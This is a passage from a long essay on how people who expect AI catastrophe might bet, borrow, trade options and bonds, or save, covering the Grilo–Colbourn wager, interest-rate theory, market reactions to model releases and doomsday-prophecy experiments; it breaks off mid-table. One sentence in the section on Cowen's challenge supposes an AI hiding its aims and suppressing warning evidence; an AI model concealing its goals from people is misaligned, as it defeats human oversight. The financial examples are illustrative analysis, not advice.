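Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 in return for the €10,000 that Grilo gave PauseAI. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to a charity. If he has died by then, the money goes to the last charity he named, currently The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals. The terms don't mention AI, so Colbourn would owe nothing if some other disaster killed him and all his heirs.

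Colbourn would have preferred a five-year term but accepted a shorter one to get the first bet of this kind made. Grilo calculated that the chance of doom is about 50% over 3.67 years and 67.5% over five. The shorter term therefore raised Colbourn's expected repayment from €6,500 to about €10,000.

The bet is still open in December 2026. Colbourn has since made the deals with bruce and Caplan, so if the world survives, he will owe both Grilo and bruce money in January 2028.

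The two men had very different estimates of the danger. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. He reasoned that mammal species usually last about a million years, which suggests a yearly risk of one in a million, and guessed that the true figure was a tenth of that because humans had tight control over AI. Colbourn answered that mammals' record was hardly relevant, since almost none of that million years involved significant technology. He thought a better comparison was the way *Homo sapiens* had wiped out less intelligent hominids.

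Colbourn is right that the lifespans of other mammals are weak evidence of how long a species that builds AI will last. But his comparison doesn't give a probability either, and his 90% depends on his judgement of how hard it would be to control a much more powerful AI.

### The altruist's condition

Let A0 be the good that a euro does if someone donates it now, and A1 the good that a euro does on the repayment date in a survival world. An altruist with no cheaper source of money gains from a small prepaid bet when

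A0 > k(1 − d)A1.

This is the earlier condition for personal spending, except that the good donations do replaces the bettor's own enjoyment. If k is 2, a euro now has to do more good than a euro later if the altruist thinks doom is 50% likely, and 1.8 times as much good if they think it is 10% likely.

One reader told Colbourn that his argument for a pause would hold even if AGI carried only a 1% risk of doom. A risk that small may be a good reason to campaign for a pause, but someone with that estimate should refuse Grilo's terms unless they think a euro now does about twice as much good as a euro later.

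Colbourn said that a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double that sum in 2028. If he is right, the bet passes the test even if the probability of doom is zero.

This is hard to defend on the grounds that money arriving after AGI is useless, because Colbourn only has to repay in worlds that survive until 2028, and in most of those AGI hasn't arrived yet. Grilo's version of Colbourn's numbers gives a 45% chance that AGI hasn't come by January 2028 and a 5.5% chance that it has come and people have survived it. So in about nine out of ten survival worlds, Colbourn would hand over €20,000 while the danger he fears still lay ahead.

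His claim therefore holds only if early campaigning is much more effective than late campaigning. That could be true if a young movement uses its first donations to recruit people who then raise more money, but governments may listen more closely once the danger is easier to see.

### A trade between causes

Before the bet, Grilo had given 78% of his donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety. He had grown sceptical of that work and now thought animal welfare was a better cause. He was looking for someone very worried about AI to bet against, so that he could put the winnings towards animal welfare.

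Suppose he gives the PauseAI donation no value. Investing the €10,000 at 5% a year would have given him €12,000 for animals in 2028. He expected to receive about 90% of what Colbourn owed, or €18,000, so he expected the bet to leave €6,000 more for animals. If Colbourn thinks doom is 50% likely and a euro now does twice as much good as a euro later, he gets €20,000 worth of good, measured in later euros, for an expected repayment of €10,000.

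Both bettors expect to gain partly because they disagree about how likely doom is. If Grilo also thought it was 50% likely, he could expect only €9,000 from the bet, and would do better to give the €10,000 to an animal charity immediately.

Their causes also differ in how urgently they need the money. Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal grants at Open Philanthropy, expected a dollar given to help farm animals to do almost as much good in January 2028 as in 2024. Grilo's donation could therefore wait and still do almost as much good, while Colbourn thought a delay would make his much less useful. If they had swapped donations on the same day, with Grilo giving €10,000 to PauseAI and Colbourn giving €10,000 to The Humane League, neither cause would have gained anything.

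Colbourn also approved of Grilo's concern for animals, so he needn't consider the repayment a complete loss. The commenter mlsbt used this to answer Stein-Perlman, whose hypothetical bank loan would have saved Colbourn at least €5,000. Under the bet, if Colbourn pays in full, animal charities get €20,000 in 2028 instead of the €12,000 Grilo could have given them anyway. Paying €5,000 more than he would for the loan to get the charities €8,000 more is worthwhile for Colbourn if he thinks a euro does at least 63% as much good with an animal charity as he could do with it himself.

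This would be a sound reason to prefer the bet, but it doesn't seem to have been Colbourn's. He said he would have gone ahead whatever Grilo planned to do with the winnings.

### What Grilo expects for the chickens

Grilo estimated that his bet would improve about 71,500 years of chicken life. He subtracted the €10,000 he had paid from the €18,000 he expected, and converted the difference to $8,720. The researcher Saulius had estimated that campaigns to make companies treat chickens better improved an average of 41 years of chicken life per dollar. Open Philanthropy thought the next dollar would achieve about a fifth as much, so Grilo used 8.2 years per dollar.

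Grilo estimated that each dollar spent on the chicken campaigns does as much good as preventing the loss of 15 years of healthy human life. On that estimate, the bet would do as much good as saving 2,570 human lives, at about $3.40 each. A reader who gives much less weight to a chicken's suffering than Grilo does would arrive at far fewer lives.

Regardless of anyone's view of chickens, the estimate is also too high if Grilo would otherwise have invested the money and donated it in 2028. He had said he needed to get back 1.2 times his money to match the stock market, but here he subtracts only the original €10,000. Subtracting €12,000 reduces the gain from €8,000 to €6,000, or about 53,600 years of chicken life. His figure is right if he would otherwise have given the €10,000 to the chickens in 2024.

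One reader asked whether he had allowed for the money The Humane League spends on things other than corporate campaigns. He hadn't, and had assumed its other work was equally effective.

### Savings, a loan or the bet

One reader wrote under Grilo's post that "no beliefs make this rational for Greg." Stein-Perlman pointed out that Colbourn could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own money, and that if he couldn't afford to, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn could pay in 2028.

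An altruist should choose whichever source of money costs least if the world survives, just as someone spending the money on themselves should. This is true however likely doom is and however much good the donation does.

Suppose Nadia wants to give €10,000 to a campaign. She thinks doom is 50% likely in the next four years, and that a euro she gives now will do 1.5 times as much good as one she gives afterwards. An optimist offers her k = 2.

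In one case, her savings are in start-up shares that she expects to be worth 2.5 times as much if the world survives, and only one lender will accept her, at 25% a year after inflation. In the other, her savings are in a fund that will grow by 20% over the four years, and a bank will lend to her at 10% a year after inflation. The table shows what each source would cost her if the world survives. It also shows her expected gain compared with giving nothing, measured in euros donated after the deadline.

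| Source of the €10,000 | Cost with start-up shares and expensive credit | Expected gain | Cost with an ordinary fund and a bank loan | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her savings | €25,000 | €2,500 | €12,000 | €9,000 |
| A loan | €24,400 | €2,800 | €14,600 | €7,700 |
| The bet | €20,000 | €5,000 | €20,000 | €5,000 |

The bet is the best choice in the first case and the worst in the second, although Nadia's opinion of AI is the same in both.

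Colbourn expected returns like those in the first case. He thought it would be enough for one in ten of his start-ups to succeed spectacularly or for cryptocurrency to double again. But he could borrow at about 10%, much as in the second case, so a loan would probably have been cheaper than the bet.

Relying on high returns is also a gamble. If Nadia's start-up shares grow by only 20%, the bet leaves her €8,000 worse off than if she had sold some of them to make the donation.

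Expected growth also affects Yudkowsky's objection to locking up the repayment. If the money Colbourn set aside were sure to grow to 2.5 times its value, he would need to lock up only €8,000, less than the donation. But an optimist would be foolish to accept €8,000 of start-up shares or cryptocurrency as full security for €20,000. According to Colbourn, Yudkowsky never answered his last question in their exchange on X.

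Nadia can use more than one source. In the second case, she could give away her savings, borrow all the bank will lend her, and then bet as well, because each does more good than it costs.

Grilo noted that funders should move money from the periods when it does the least good to those when it does the most, until an extra euro does equal good in each. A large foundation might manage that, but one donor can give everything they have and barely change the good done by the next euro.

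So the prepaid bet suits an altruist who has already given away their savings and can't borrow any more. Colbourn wasn't in that position. He was nearly always fully invested, and said his investments included plenty of assets he could easily sell. If he thought a euro for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than two in 2028, he should have sold some of those assets first, unless he expected them to much more than double in value.

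### Can €10,000 change the risk?

Another reader called the bet a sure loss for Colbourn, who would have to pay if he was wrong and would be dead if he was right. Someone replied that Colbourn was using the money to prevent doom, or at least delay it. If the donation worked, he would have to pay the €20,000 and would be delighted to.

The chance of that is tiny, but a tiny chance could be enough. Colbourn's expected repayment was about €10,000. Suppose he could otherwise have used that money to save two lives, at €5,000 each. With eight billion people alive, the donation would save more lives on average if it cut the probability of doom by more than one in four billion.

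Nobody can measure an effect that small, or rule out that a donation does slightly more harm than good. Judging the whole campaign is more useful. If €100 million of campaigning would lower the chance of doom by one percentage point, a proportional share for €10,000 would lower it by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives on average. If the campaign would fail however much money it had, Colbourn's €10,000 achieves nothing. The small size of his donation is therefore a weak objection, and the main doubt is whether campaigning for a pause works.

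The plan works only if PauseAI turns donations into political pressure, several governments agree to stop, and the agreement holds until AI is safe. A reader who shared most of Colbourn's fears thought that the pause might have to last for millions of years and that many people alive today would rather risk AGI.

People who expect doom would still value a shorter pause. Delaying the end of the world by one second would give eight billion people a combined 250 or so more years of life. People who expect AI to cure diseases would count the same delay as a loss.

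Grilo's estimate of the risk makes the donation look much less important. At one in ten million a year, the chance of extinction during the bet is about one in 2.7 million. Even if his €10,000 had removed that risk completely, it would have saved about 2,900 living people on average, only slightly more than the 2,570 lives he compared the benefit for chickens to. He could therefore think it absurd to give the money to PauseAI for its own sake and still be happy to do so as his side of a trade.

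High stakes also don't show that a bet is the right way to pay for the work. If €10,000 for PauseAI would save 8,000 lives on average, it would do so whether the money came from Grilo, a bank or Colbourn's own savings. The bet can add a donation from someone who wouldn't otherwise have given to the cause. That is an advantage if the pessimist has run out of money, but Grilo ends up paying for the donation only if doom comes or Colbourn defaults.

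An activist who thinks money will be more useful later can make a different kind of bet. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the activist Remmelt treats a wager on a crash as a hedge. If the market crashes, he intends to give his winnings to someone who will organize communities to resist the weakened AI companies. His opponent, Marcus, is an experienced trader who hopes to make a profit and will probably donate it. Unlike Colbourn, who wanted his money before it was too late to fight the companies, Remmelt would get his when he thinks they are easiest to fight.

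## Trading on catastrophe in financial markets

A pessimist who can't find an optimist to bet with can still trade with strangers in financial markets, which offer many ways to profit from bad news. The economist Tyler Cowen has been urging people who fear AI to do this since at least 2024, when he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* that they could short some markets or "go long volatility", and send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering before the end.

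Cowen made the advice more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026). He says a worried person should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on options that pay if share prices collapse, and keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments. He suspects that people who won't do this don't really believe AI will turn out so badly.

### Shorting shares and buying puts

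To short a share, you borrow it, sell it, and promise to return an identical share later. If you sell at $100 and buy back at $60, you keep $40. If you buy back at $300, you lose $200, and your potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. The lender also wants collateral, and more of it as the price rises. So a short seller usually can't spend the $100 in the meantime, whereas a pessimist in a prepaid bet can spend the optimist's money at once.

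A short seller who correctly predicts a collapse can also lose money if it comes too late. If AI shares triple first, the lender may force the short seller out of the trade long before the collapse. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* cites Keynes's saying that markets can stay irrational longer than a trader can stay solvent.

A put option limits the loss. It gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and $1 buys the right to sell it at 60 within the next year. Traders call this put far out of the money, because it pays nothing on the final date unless the index has dropped by more than 40%. If the index falls to 40, the put pays $20. A pessimist who spent $5,000 on these puts would collect $100,000 in such a crash and lose the $5,000 if the index ended the year at 60 or higher.

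At those prices, the puts break even if the yearly chance of the crash is 5%, counting only crashes that the pessimist survives with time to use the money. Someone who puts the yearly chance of doom at 10%, but expects markets to crash first in only one case out of five, has a 2% chance that the puts pay off because of AI. Even if ordinary crashes add another 1%, the total is below 5%, so that person should not buy. Someone who puts doom at only 1% a year should buy if they also see a 6% yearly chance of an AI disaster that crashes the market but leaves most people alive.

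Many pessimists object that they don't know when the end will come. Cowen answers that they can buy new options each year instead of ones lasting ten years, and that a put gains value as other traders become nervous, well before the index falls to 60. But buying puts through ten quiet years would still cost $50,000, half of what the puts would pay in the crash.

Cowen adds in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that if the world ends suddenly, a person who bought puts out of savings dies without having consumed any less. That is true, but it only slightly changes the price worth paying for the puts. A 10% chance of sudden doom during the year lowers the break-even chance of a crash from 5% to 4.5%.

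Buying volatility means betting that prices will swing more than other traders expect. A trader can do this by buying both puts and calls. A call gives the right to buy at a fixed price, so it pays off when prices soar. Buying both would suit someone who expects AI to make the world very strange but doesn't know whether share prices will rise or fall. Some funds hold futures on the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in American shares, but these funds are expensive to keep. One lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and during the Covid panic it recovered only to its level from about three and a half years earlier.

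### Buying AI shares instead

Tom Chivers, the writer Cowen was answering in August 2026, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees some risk that AI will kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that most of the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was to buy. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which he did profitably, and some recommend buying large amounts of call options that pay only if the whole market rises steeply. He thinks this advice follows from their beliefs, because they expect AI to become immensely powerful and think it might then cause extinction, and only the first belief much affects an investment. He sees the opposite of their view as the belief that AI is a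 bubble.

Cowen has little respect for this answer because an investor who buys shares can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. He thinks only short positions show what somebody believes. Strange Loop Canon similarly treats Nvidia shares as a bet that AI will become big, not that it will become deadly. Both are right if the purpose is to test a prediction of doom. But someone who wants money to spend before extinction should buy whatever they expect to rise before then.

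Chivers's objection holds against shorting but is much weaker against puts. The table shows what an investor who starts with $100,000 would have after a year. It uses the same put prices as before and leaves out dividends, fees and interest on cash.

| What happens to the index | All in shares | $95,000 in shares, $5,000 in puts | Short $100,000 of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It triples | $300,000 | $285,000 | a debt of $100,000 |
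| It rises by 5% | $105,000 | $99,750 | $95,000 |
| It falls by 60% | $40,000 | $138,000 | $160,000 |

The investor with puts gives up only a twentieth of the boom and ends the crash richer than before. So someone who expects a boom can still sensibly own some puts if they think a crash is likely enough.

If AI shares climb until the day everyone dies, put options on them never pay out. A shareholder does better, but only by selling some shares before then and spending the money. If the boom leads to abundance instead, call options will pay out, but money may be worth less by then.

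### Why fear should raise interest rates

A bond is a promise of fixed payments, and its yield is the yearly return it gives a buyer at today's price. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds fall, and long-term bonds fall the most. Suppose a bond promises $100 of today's purchasing power in 30 years. At a yield of 1.6% after inflation it costs about $62, and at 3% it costs about $41. Anyone who shorted the bond before yields rose would make about $21, a third of the original price.

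Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think long-term bonds are the best place to look for signs of what investors believe about AI. They argue that extinction and very fast growth would both give people less reason to save, so the expectation of either should raise real interest rates. The usual equation is

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ (rho) measures how heavily people discount the future, because they are impatient or may not live to see it. σ (sigma) measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which some researchers think AI could produce, gives 31%.

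Extinction enters through ρ. A 5% yearly chance of it adds about five percentage points to the rate, even if nobody expects faster growth.

This is the saver's condition from the two-date model, applied to a whole economy. One frightened saver can spend more without affecting the interest rate. If everybody tries to, there aren't enough goods to go round, and the rate has to rise until people are willing to wait. With logarithmic utility and no impatience, the market growth factor must be

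R = (c1/c0)/(1 − d).

If consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years, R is 1.22. A 50% chance of doom at the end of the decade doubles R to 2.44, and the interest rate would then be about 9.3% a year.

Real yields have been far below that. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Yields rose afterwards, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives an average of about 4.25% for long-term Treasury bonds before inflation, or perhaps 2% in real terms. Halperin was still discussing why the growth that Silicon Valley expects wasn't yet showing up in interest rates in March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

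Chow and his co-authors think investors may be right that neither extinction nor explosive growth is close. If investors are wrong, a pessimist can borrow at low interest rates or short long-term bonds and wait for yields to rise. They roughly estimate that traders could then make at least $1 trillion in Treasury bonds alone.

The equation isn't precise enough to show whether investors fear a small risk of extinction. With ordinary growth of 2% and no danger from AI, it already gives 3%, well above the 1.6% that bonds were paying at the end of 2022. Bond prices could therefore reflect a 1% yearly chance of extinction without our being able to tell, though a 10% chance would be much easier to detect.

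Uncertainty also pushes the other way. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish redefine σ as people's willingness to move consumption between dates, which is the inverse of its earlier meaning. They then add a term for the variance of growth, Var:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²).

People who think AI might make them either much richer or much poorer save more in case they end up poor. If σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this lowers the interest rate by two points. Expecting a catastrophe with survivors would also tend to lower rates, because survivors would need savings. So a pessimist who shorts bonds profits if other investors start to fear death, but can lose money if they start to fear poverty.

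The growth half of the argument has another weakness. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that people would have no reason to save less if new products kept money valuable to them as they grew richer. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates in that case.

### Who else has to believe it

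Yudkowsky answered the argument in a comment under the post by Chow and colleagues. He asked readers to imagine that Omega, a being whose predictions are never wrong, tells them that everyone will die in 2030. He said they should then stop saving for retirement, but denied that they could use the news to profit in the bond market over the next two years.

A trader who short-sells an overpriced bond makes money only if its price falls, which happens when other people come to agree that it is overpriced. Usually an event persuades them. A trader who foresees a pandemic, for example, profits once it arrives and everyone can see that it has. Extinction would leave nobody to persuade, so a trader betting on it would have to wait for others to be convinced beforehand, early enough to spend the money.

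Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely, even if the evidence became alarming. Suppose a few bond traders take the danger seriously but see that most people will go on saving as before. They don't bet on doom, because if they are right they die before they are paid, and if they are wrong they look foolish and may be fired. A more far-sighted trader who expects this has no reason to trade ahead of them. On this view, low yields in 2026 show only that investors don't expect a general belief in imminent doom to take hold in the next few years, and are not evidence about whether doom is coming.

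He also doubted that anyone could predict how bonds would react to something so strange. Before Covid, a trader could reasonably guess that people would soon be frightened and that puts would become more expensive, and he knew of at least one person, Wei Dai, who made a large profit that way. But hardly anyone foresaw the whole path of prices, interest rates and inflation that followed.

One reader replied that Omega's news would still be worth money, because you could take out a loan that fell due after the end. This is right, but it supports Yudkowsky's personal conclusion rather than his market one. A few well-informed people can move a price because a trader who finds a mispriced share can reinvest the profit again and again. Someone who has spent their loan on a holiday has nothing left to trade with, so they can't move prices this way.

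Large institutions have little reason to trade on the risk of extinction. Pension funds hold long-term bonds to pay future pensions, and a manager who sold them because humanity might be extinct by 2045 could get into legal trouble without gaining anything personally. Hedge funds can sell more freely, but they mostly care about what bonds will be worth next month or next year.

A more serious reply came from another reader, who expected a period of faster growth, together with AI terrorism or wars, before any final catastrophe. Interest rates would then probably rise while traders could still enjoy their profits. A pessimist who shorts bonds for this reason is betting on faster growth. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out this rise in rates, because people who come to expect rapid growth will be able to observe it, and they needn't believe in doom at all.

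Cowen also argues that warning signs should persuade others. He asks why the pessimist is convinced now if twenty more years of evidence won't convince a single extra investor. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he says his advice requires only that prices fall when people recognize that doom might be coming.

That is a much lower bar than general agreement. Suppose a share pays a dividend of $3 that grows by 2% a year, and investors want a return of 5%. The share is worth

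$3 / (0.05 − 0.02) = $100.

If investors come to believe that there is a 2% chance of extinction each year and demand a yearly return two percentage points higher to compensate, the price falls to $60. A frightened minority might not be enough to lower the price, however. Extinction would make cash and gold as useless as shares, so investors have no safer asset to move into. Prices fall only if investors would rather spend their money than keep it, or if they also fear disasters that would leave them alive with worthless shares.

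Cowen's challenge is strong against pessimists who expect years of visible accidents before the end, since they ought to own some puts unless these are too expensive. It is weak against anyone who expects AI to seem safe and profitable until it takes over. Cowen finds it absurd that such a person could foresee what nobody else will notice in time, but a good argument can fail to persuade most investors, and an AI hiding its aims would try to stop the evidence from appearing. *betting on ai risk* starts from the view that Yudkowsky is probably wrong, but ends by agreeing that people who can't say how or when doom will come have very little to bet on.

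### How bonds have reacted to new models

If a major new AI model convinces investors that doom or explosive growth is nearer than they had thought, long-term yields should rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such changes in yields. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

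Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. It began before the models were released, perhaps because outside experts had already seen some of them.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. For ten-year bonds, falls as large as the real one were very rare in the three weeks on either side of the random dates (p < 0.01). After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.039. Over six weeks on either side, it was 0.132, too high to rule out chance with much confidence.

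They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their estimated arrival date for general AI earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13. The clear drop in yields came with the first group, and there was no matching rise with the second.

In a simple version of the standard theory, the average release would have cut either expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning doom or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost three points. It is hard to believe that investors became that much less worried about extinction, or that much less hopeful about an end to scarcity, as powerful new models came out.

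A change in the chance of doom can't be the whole explanation. Doom would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in how much investors fear it shouldn't affect their relative price. But that relative price did move for long-term bonds around the releases.

For a trader, which way yields move matters more than why. When yields fall by 0.1 percentage points, a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years gains about 2%. A pessimist who had shorted such bonds to profit from alarm at new AI models would typically have lost about that much around a release. Shares were no easy alternative, since neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a lasting pattern around the same dates.

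Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models, of which 24 were closed and 23 had open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones. The combined effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so it isn't obvious why investors would find one reassuring and the other alarming. They may care who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

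Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer and those that pushed it back, while Andrews and Farboodi got their clearest results from that comparison. A pessimist who shorted bonds only around open releases would have done well in Björkegren's sample, but would have had to know the pattern beforehand. With so few releases and so much other news, neither paper's pattern is a sound basis for a trade.

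Caleb Maresca's new model gives one reason good news about AI might lower yields. In his earlier model, households competed to own capital before AI arrived, and interest rates rose. In the new one, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

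Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may move wealth towards people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds gain little or see their wages lose value. Those savers expect to be poorer, so they save more and accept lower yields. Other economists think yields could also fall because AI makes rich households richer and they save a larger share of their income, or because faster growth makes government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the last idea, because the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases.

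If Maresca is right, a pessimist who shorts bonds could correctly predict that AI will transform the economy and still lose money. Shares would be the better choice, although their high return is partly compensation for the risk of large losses. But low interest rates would make it cheaper for pessimists to borrow money and spend it before the catastrophe they expect.

### Tickets to a refuge

Strange Loop Canon imagines asking a bank to create a more suitable instrument, such as a swap. The pessimist would pay regular premiums, and the bank would pay out if AI caused a catastrophe. The swap would be expensive, the bank might not survive the catastrophe, and even if it did, money might no longer buy much.

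Robin Hanson has proposed trading tickets to refuges built to keep people alive through a catastrophe. A ticket holder could use the ticket if disaster struck, or sell it beforehand if other people became more afraid. Because the payoff is a place in the refuge, it doesn't depend on banks or money still working, but the holder has to trust whoever runs the refuge to let them in.

Suppose a ticket is valid for one year, and buyers would value a place at $2 million if they needed it. They think a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening that year, and that the refuge would save its occupants in half of such cases. The ticket is worth

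0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $10,000.

If buyers decide the chance of catastrophe is 3%, the price rises to $30,000. A pessimist who bought early can then keep the place, or sell it while the world is still normal and triple their money.

In total extinction the refuge fails too, and the ticket is worth nothing. Its price therefore reflects only the disasters that people in the refuge could survive. Suppose AI leads buyers to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 3%, but they also decide that the refuge would save its occupants in only a tenth of cases, because a hostile AI would find it. The ticket is then worth $6,000, so the pessimist who paid $10,000 has lost money even though the estimated chance of catastrophe has tripled.

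## How people behave when they expect the end

Trading bonds or options takes some skill, but anyone who expects doom can run down their savings or apply for a loan. When Caplan announced his 2026 bet with Colbourn, he said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thought pessimists would obviously borrow like this if they took their own view seriously.

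AI pessimists aren't the first people to expect the end. Economists have studied what others did with their money when they thought the world would end soon, or that they would die young.

### The prophecy of 21 May 2011

Harold Camping, an American radio host, predicted that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on Earth for five months, until God destroyed it in October. Camping's followers therefore expected money to be useless to them after 21 May, whether they were saved or not.

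Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered some of these followers money before and after that date. They set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays in May 2011. For comparison, they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe Judgment Day is near, but their church rejects attempts to date it. The final sample was 23 followers of Camping's network, Family Radio, and 29 Adventists.

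Each person got a sheet showing 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. A coin toss decided whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew one of the balls. A person who had circled that amount got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else got a $5 check that day.

People did best by answering honestly, because what they circled affected only which check they got, not the size of the later one. Someone who didn't mind waiting and thought the world had a 50% chance of ending would want the later check to be at least $10. At 80%, they would want at least $25.

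This choice avoids much of the ambiguity of a loan. Hanson had objected that people might accept an apocalypse bet because they need cash, but few people need $5 badly enough to give up $500 for it. Nobody went into debt, so nobody could be planning to default. The participants chose in private, so they had little reason to show off their faith. The Adventists' answers show how much extra people normally want for waiting four weeks and trusting a stranger's check.

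The median Adventist wanted $7. Only one of the 23 Family Radio members would wait for less than $500, and that person wanted $200.

The earlier formula for a prepaid bet shows how strongly they must have believed. Taking $5 now instead of $500 later is like accepting a bet with k = 100. If we set R at 1.4, the growth the median Adventist wanted, the choice makes sense only when

d > 1 − 1.4/100 = 98.6%.

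Augenblick and colleagues arrive at the same figure. By this formula, even the person who asked for $200 was 96.5% sure.

The researchers also varied how much this belief would cost. Some participants' choices had a 50% chance of counting, and others' had a 6% chance. When the choice counted, someone who expected life to go on could have won $79 on average, so insisting on the $5 cost an average of about $37 in the first group and less than $5 in the second. The believers made much the same choices in both groups.

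With 23 volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of cost. The sums were also small because an ethics board had ruled out larger ones, so nobody knows what the believers would have done if offered $5 million. In the paper's model, people choose to believe completely because only complete faith earns them heaven. But a follower with some doubts might have refused the later money because accepting it felt like a betrayal of God.

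Still, the followers don't seem to have been pretending. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment. News reports also described followers who acted on the prophecy by emptying their bank accounts or closing their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were making similar decisions.

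Most people who fear AI are more like the Adventists, who expected the end but couldn't name the day. On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40%, yet they asked for ordinary amounts of money. These answers are consistent, because a 40% chance spread over 40 years is only about 0.1% in any four weeks, which would add less than a cent to the $7.

When 21 May passed quietly, many followers changed the date instead of giving up the belief. Two hours after the predicted time, the moderator of their online forum posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping had got the time wrong and that the saved would be taken at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed too, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. This should worry an optimist, because someone who still expects the end soon is less likely to repay them.

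### Nuclear war and early death

The economist Joel Slemrod, at one point with the political scientist Bruce Russett, studied whether people who feared nuclear war saved less. Chow and colleagues reviewed a small group of papers on this question and reported that people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less during the Cold War, but warned that the evidence has severe limitations.

These findings are correlations, and people who are short of money or generally pessimistic may both save little and expect a war. A nuclear war would also leave survivors, so fear of one could give people a reason to save more.

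Beliefs about one's own death are easier to study, because researchers can compare them with actual death rates. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed people about how long they expected to live and found that the young were too pessimistic and the old too optimistic. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but thinks it is 92.8%, so his estimate of his risk of dying in that time is twelve times the actual risk.

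In a standard model of lifetime saving, simulated young people with such beliefs saved 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs. In the survey itself, people's beliefs about survival were correlated with how much they saved, but this doesn't prove that the beliefs were the cause.

A large fall in saving may mean only a small rise in spending. If someone who earns $50,000 and saves $5,000 spends an extra $1,300, their saving falls by 26% but their spending rises by only about 3%. So if fear of AI affects people's behaviour, it is more likely to show up in their pension contributions than in lavish holidays.

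Better evidence of cause and effect comes from Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times. Chow and colleagues report that people saved more and spent more on education when the treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study there, researchers told people who underestimated their life expectancy how long they could expect to live, and those people invested more in farming and livestock.

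Huntington's disease, an inherited illness, lowers life expectancy to around 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who find out later. This suggests that expecting a shorter life makes people invest less in the future, though a diagnosis can disrupt studies in other ways.

People seem to change their non-medical spending surprisingly little after a terminal diagnosis, but this is weak evidence of how people would spend if they expected human extinction. A dying person may be too ill to enjoy a long trip, may need the money for treatment, and usually leaves behind people who can inherit what is left. A healthy person who expects everyone to die in five years has none of these reasons to keep their savings.

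### What people who fear AI do about their pensions

The evidence on how people behave when they expect AI to end humanity is mostly interviews and anecdotes. In 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how their fears had affected their finances. The answers in this table come from Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and a fuller Greek account, Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026).

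| Expert | Estimate of the danger from AI | Retirement saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Contributes as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans much as he otherwise would |
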